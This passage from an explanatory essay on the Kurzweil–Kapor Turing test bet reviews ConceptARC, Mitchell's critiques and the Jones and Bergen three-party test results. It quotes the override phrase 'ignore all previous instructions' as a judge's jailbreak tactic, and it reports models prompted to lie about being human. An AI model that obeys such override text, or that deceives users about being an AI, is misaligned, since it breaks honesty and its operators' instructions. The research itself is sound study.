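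The researchers also examined the rules that solvers gave in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

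The comparison is less clear than those two figures suggest, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. Depending on how many of those were the intended rules, people solved between 54 and about 68 per cent of the puzzles in the intended way. o3 solved at most about 55 per cent that way, roughly level with the low end of that range. The people also worked from pictures, in which colours have no numbers to sort by, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the numerical version. They say they are challenging the assumption that a high score shows humanlike abstraction, and the evidence on that narrower point is good.

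Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When o3 received pictures and could run its own code, it solved 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. In many cases it found the rule but got the grid wrong.

Later work on newer models produced mixed results. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model they tried got 63 per cent of the grids right but solved all ten in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles, which suggests that its rules often worked for only some of a puzzle's grids. Yet the researchers found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes were very different. That is real abstraction of a kind, although the groups matched concepts like "inside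 and outside" much less well. The study left out the leading companies' proprietary models, so it may understate what the strongest ones can do.

### What a pass would prove

Kurzweil holds that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed Turing test. The judge can ask about anything, so a machine that relied on a shortcut in one area would eventually face a question outside that area. If he is right, a machine that passes such a test must have human-level intelligence.

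Mitchell took the opposite view in an August 2024 essay for *Science*, "The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence". She argued that fluent conversation isn't conclusive proof of general intelligence.

Mitchell bases her case partly on chess. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play at the highest level, but Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Mitchell made the comparison again on the Quanta Magazine podcast, wondering whether AI's recent successes in mathematics would carry over to other fields or, like Deep Blue's, stay confined to one. The chess example shows that people can be badly wrong about what a task requires. But conversation is a much broader task than chess, because a judge can ask about chess, mathematics, hamburgers or anything else.

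She also points to the ELIZA effect, the human tendency to attribute understanding to a program that converses. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, used simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. Some users felt that it understood them even though they knew it was a machine. On the podcast, Mitchell made a similar point with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse had been reading people's faces, since it failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

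This objection is strong against tests in which a casual judge chats with a single partner. It is weaker when the judge must compare the machine with human foils, as in the bet, because a judge who is generous to everyone gives the machine no advantage over the humans. Judges can also be biased towards suspecting a machine. Cameron Jones, who ran Turing tests at UC San Diego, told Communications of the ACM that players expect models to do well and so are more likely to mistake a human for a human-sounding model.

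Mitchell's remaining argument comes from neuroscience, which suggests that language and reasoning are largely separate in the brain. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. Brain scans show little activity in the language areas during such tasks. If the two abilities are separate, a machine might have language without reasoning.

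However, the stroke patients show that people can reason without language, while Mitchell's argument requires evidence that language can be fluent without reasoning. Some evidence for this comes from people whose speech is much more fluent than their reasoning. Even so, a judge could spend two hours asking about unfamiliar problems, which would test reasoning through language much as a written exam does. Mitchell's arguments therefore count heavily against a short, friendly chat as a test of intelligence, but much less against a long interview by someone who knows what to ask. A machine that passed such an interview would probably have much of the intelligence that Kurzweil expects, at least for problems that people can pose in words.

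### Whether the goalposts have moved

An obvious complaint is that people raise the standard whenever machines meet it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard cites Hofstadter's observation that we redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever a machine gains an ability that once seemed uniquely human. Béchard notes that GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test in 2025 barely made the news. A friend suggested to him that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Pantsar (2025) similarly observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that virtually every AI textbook presents the Turing test as important, yet reports of programs passing it have had relatively little effect.

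Mitchell could answer that loose tests were never the standard. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on strict rules in 2002, long before any machine came close to meeting them, and ELIZA, a simple program, had impressed casual users decades earlier. Someone who dismisses a five-minute pass and waits for a two-hour one hasn't changed the standard.

This doesn't help with her further claim that even a fluent machine might lack general intelligence, or with the Winograd schemas. In a 2021 essay, she introduced the schemas as "perhaps the best way" to assess machine understanding, but also explained why near-human scores on them weren't enough. In her defence, she identified a specific fault in the test that others could check, and she had warned that it wasn't perfect.

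Mitchell hasn't said what result would satisfy her, and this is the main weakness in her position. On the podcast, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her what would count as evidence that a machine understands. She replied that the word has many meanings, and mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types of understanding. She cited models that write a coherent short story and then fail oddly when asked about it, and suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding along many such dimensions. That is a sensible research programme, but it lets her reject almost any single result, which Kapor could no longer do once he had agreed to the rules of the bet.

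## How language models measure up to the rules of the bet

In June 2014, people began congratulating Kurzweil on winning the bet. The University of Reading had announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was the first program to pass the Turing test. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, it had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats at the Royal Society. The organisers took their 30 per cent pass mark from Turing's forecast about the year 2000.

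The other 20 judges weren't fooled. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argued that judges should do no better than chance against a machine that passes, and these judges had been right almost 70 per cent of the time. They also had less than the full five minutes for each chat. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who was one of the judges, said that they held two chats at once and that the system was often slow to respond.

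Kurzweil didn't claim the money. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he called the congratulations premature. He thought naive judges were easy to fool in five minutes, and that posing as a child with imperfect English effectively restricted the conversation. When he tried the program himself, he put two marbles in an imaginary bowl, added two more and asked for the total. It replied that it had forgotten the exact number. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it. He had predicted in 2005 that there would be early claims of this kind and that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk them.

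His complaints about short chats, naive judges and a convenient persona also apply, to varying degrees, to the best results LLMs have achieved since.

### From two-party to three-party tests

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-party test whose results first appeared in 2024. After a five-minute conversation, judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. They called real people human 67 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent of the time.

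In her August 2024 essay for *Science*, Mitchell pointed out that no machine had passed a three-party test with expert judges and longer conversations. At the time, LLMs were failing much easier versions. In earlier three-party tests, judges had identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

That changed with *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released as a preprint in March 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the foil. The judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

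They told every LLM that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also supplied recent news and details that a participant would know, such as the pay. In some games they added a persona, telling the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The win rates were as follows:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
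|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, the machine would win half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't just guessing.

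Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each contestant with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted this idea better than many real people did. They suggest that the humans might have caught up if they, like GPT-4.5, had been told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in half of all games. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Most of these conversations were therefore much gentler than the interrogation Kurzweil and Kapor had in mind.

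Asking about human experience, which Kapor had expected to expose the machine, was one of the least effective approaches in this study. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer such questions easily because their training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override what the model has been told. Few judges tried either, and those who did may just have been better judges.

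Judges tended to be right when they chose a contestant as the human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. This fits Kurzweil's view that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass. The persona of a laconic teenager probably helped with that, since people wouldn't expect a teenager like that to know everything.

The models needed this help. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Ben Bergen says that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. This limitation wouldn't matter much in the bet, because *A Wager on the Turing Test* allows the computer to use any software and to invent a history, so Kurzweil's side could presumably write it a persona. The rules don't even exclude the persona of a 13-year-old with poor English, although the committee might object.

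### Did ChatGPT lose to ELIZA?

Gary Marcus objected that ChatGPT without the persona loses to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The two played against humans and never against each other, but Marcus is right that GPT-4o had a lower win rate. The gap was only two percentage points and wasn't statistically significant, so it is fairer to call it a tie.

The objection doesn't fit GPT-4.5, which won 36 per cent of its games without the persona, compared with ELIZA's 23 per cent. The difference wasn't significant in either group of participants alone, but if one combines the groups and treats every game as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

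It is still strange that ELIZA came anywhere near a modern LLM. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave like the AI they knew. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Marcus's comparison is therefore good evidence that a short Turing test doesn't rank machines by intelligence, but it barely weakens the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which won about three times as often as ELIZA.

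Prompting greatly affects these scores. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o scored 77 per cent with a persona in the earlier two-party study and 21 per cent without one in the three-party test. Some of that gap comes from the format, because a judge in a two-party test can call everyone human. But the lower figure doesn't show the limit of what GPT-4o could do.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

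The published paper added a longer test, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent. GPT-5's margin above half was only just statistically significant, and LLaMa-3.1's was not significant.

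Both models passed by the usual standard, so the original result didn't depend on judges having only five minutes. Still, there are some signs that more time helps the judge. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate was 65 per cent in the five-minute games and 56 per cent in the 15-minute ones, though that drop could easily be chance, and the two sets of games had different participants. In the five-minute games, judges also did better against LLaMa when the conversation lasted longer, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference to their accuracy.

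Extrapolating from this to two hours would be risky. The 15 minutes covered two conversations, so each contestant got about seven and a half minutes of the judge's attention. A judge in the bet gives each candidate 16 times as much. The median conversation in the longer study had 22 messages, while a two-hour interview could easily have several hundred. A model would have many more chances to contradict itself, and a judge would have much more time to try tests like the boiled egg and the fitted sheet.

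The evidence on expert judges is also thin. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about LLMs, or used chatbots more often, weren't consistently better at spotting them. That is mildly encouraging for Kurzweil. But knowing how an LLM works doesn't necessarily make someone good at unmasking one, and the judges had no feedback between rounds and no reward for being right. The researchers leave tests with expert judges and conversations lasting hours to future work.

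The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. This could be useful to Kapor's representative on the committee. Judges and foils must be strangers, but they could come from the same city or profession, which would give the judges plenty of local or specialist knowledge to ask about. A model could have read about some of it, but probably not all.

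### The study and the bet compared

LLMs have now met one of the conditions Mitchell mentioned in 2024, the three-party format. Their conversations have become longer but are still much shorter than the bet requires, and nobody in Jones and Bergen's study served as an expert judge.

| | Jones and Bergen | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes for two conversations at once | 2 hours with each candidate |
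| Judges | Students and paid online participants, one per game | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Human foils | One | Three |
| Judge's task | Choose which of two contestants is human | Call each of four candidates human or machine, then rank them |
| Standard for passing | Judges do no better than chance over many games | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank at least equals those of two foils |

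The panel changes the odds even if the individual judges are no better. Suppose each of the three judges independently calls the computer human with probability p. All three do so with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that at least two do so is the sum:

3p² − 2p³

If p is 73 per cent, the computer convinces the panel 82 per cent of the time. If p is 30 per cent, it convinces them only 22 per cent of the time. The panel therefore raises the chances of a machine that fools most judges and lowers the chances of one that fools only a minority, such as Eugene Goostman.

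GPT-4.5's win rate can't be used as p in the formula, even if longer interviews made no difference. The result, an 82 per cent chance of convincing the panel, would be wrong because a win rate measures something different from p. In a three-party test, the judge has to choose between one human and one machine, so a perfect imitator wins 50 per cent of the time. In the bet, if the judges knew that exactly one of the four candidates was a machine and had to guess which, they would call a perfect imitator human 75 per cent of the time. It would then convince the panel 84 per cent of the time, whereas using its 50 per cent win rate as p would give only 50 per cent.

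Other differences make the bet harder. Two hours with a skilled judge could push p far below anything in the study. The judges' verdicts also aren't really independent, because all three interview the same machine and may notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, three judges would be equivalent to one, and a p of 73 per cent would give a 73 per cent chance of fooling the panel.

The formula also leaves out the ranking condition. If each judge names the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the perfect imitator that convinces the panel 84 per cent of the time meets both conditions in only about 56 per cent of trials. A machine that judges find more human than real people, as they did with GPT-4.5, would do better. So the ideal machine for the bet is one that can match judges' expectations of a person for two hours, rather than one that behaves exactly like an average person.

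### Where the bet stands

There is no public sign that anyone has held or scheduled a session. The bet's entry on Long Bets still treated the outcome as undecided in April 2026. Any comments Kapor has made on the bet since ChatGPT came out in 2022 have attracted little attention.

Kurzweil hasn't claimed victory. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that AI has passed the Turing test as people once knew it, but he still treats the bet as a more rigorous test that a machine has yet to pass. According to JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, he names three remaining weaknesses of LLMs, which he expects developers to overcome by 2029:

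- They have too little memory for the context of a conversation.
- They lack common sense about how the real world works.
- They miss social nuances that text conveys poorly, such as tone of voice and humour.

The first weakness should no longer matter for the bet. A two-hour typed conversation would probably come to about 10,000 words, and current models can process far more than that at once. The third matters less in a text-only test, and the models in the UC San Diego study did well on social style. Common sense is the weakness most likely to decide the bet, because a judge with two hours can keep inventing situations that nobody has written about.

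Kurzweil has little reason to pay for an early session while models keep improving. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, came out in August 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since. But greater intelligence won't automatically make a model seem more human, as the effect of the persona shows.

In the comments on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction site Manifold, one trader argues that Kurzweil should lose because no one will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The UC San Diego results count against this, since a prompt was enough to make ordinary models lie about being human for 15 minutes. LLaMa's developer has also published the model itself, so Kurzweil's side could train its own version for the test. The traders also suggest that one of the bettors might concede.

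Forecasters have tended to favour Kurzweil. On Metaculus, the forecast for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which 525 people had answered, was 85 per cent at the end of October 2025. It had been about 88 per cent when the *AGI When?* market opened, before the GPT-4.5 result, which doesn't seem to have made forecasters more confident.

Manifold's traders were less sure. The market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent in July 2025. It resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. Two similar markets, listed on a November 2025 copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52 and 55 per cent. Long-running play-money markets are a rather weak guide, because traders have little incentive to tie up their money for years to correct a price.

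Another Metaculus forecast, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), may be more informative. In October 2025 its estimate was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. If that estimate is a median, as is usual on Metaculus, it implies only slightly better than even odds that a machine will pass such a test before the bet's deadline. Fewer people answered this question, and its test isn't identical to the bet's. But the gap between those odds and 85 per cent is roughly what one would expect if forecasters think the committee will choose judges who are easier to fool.
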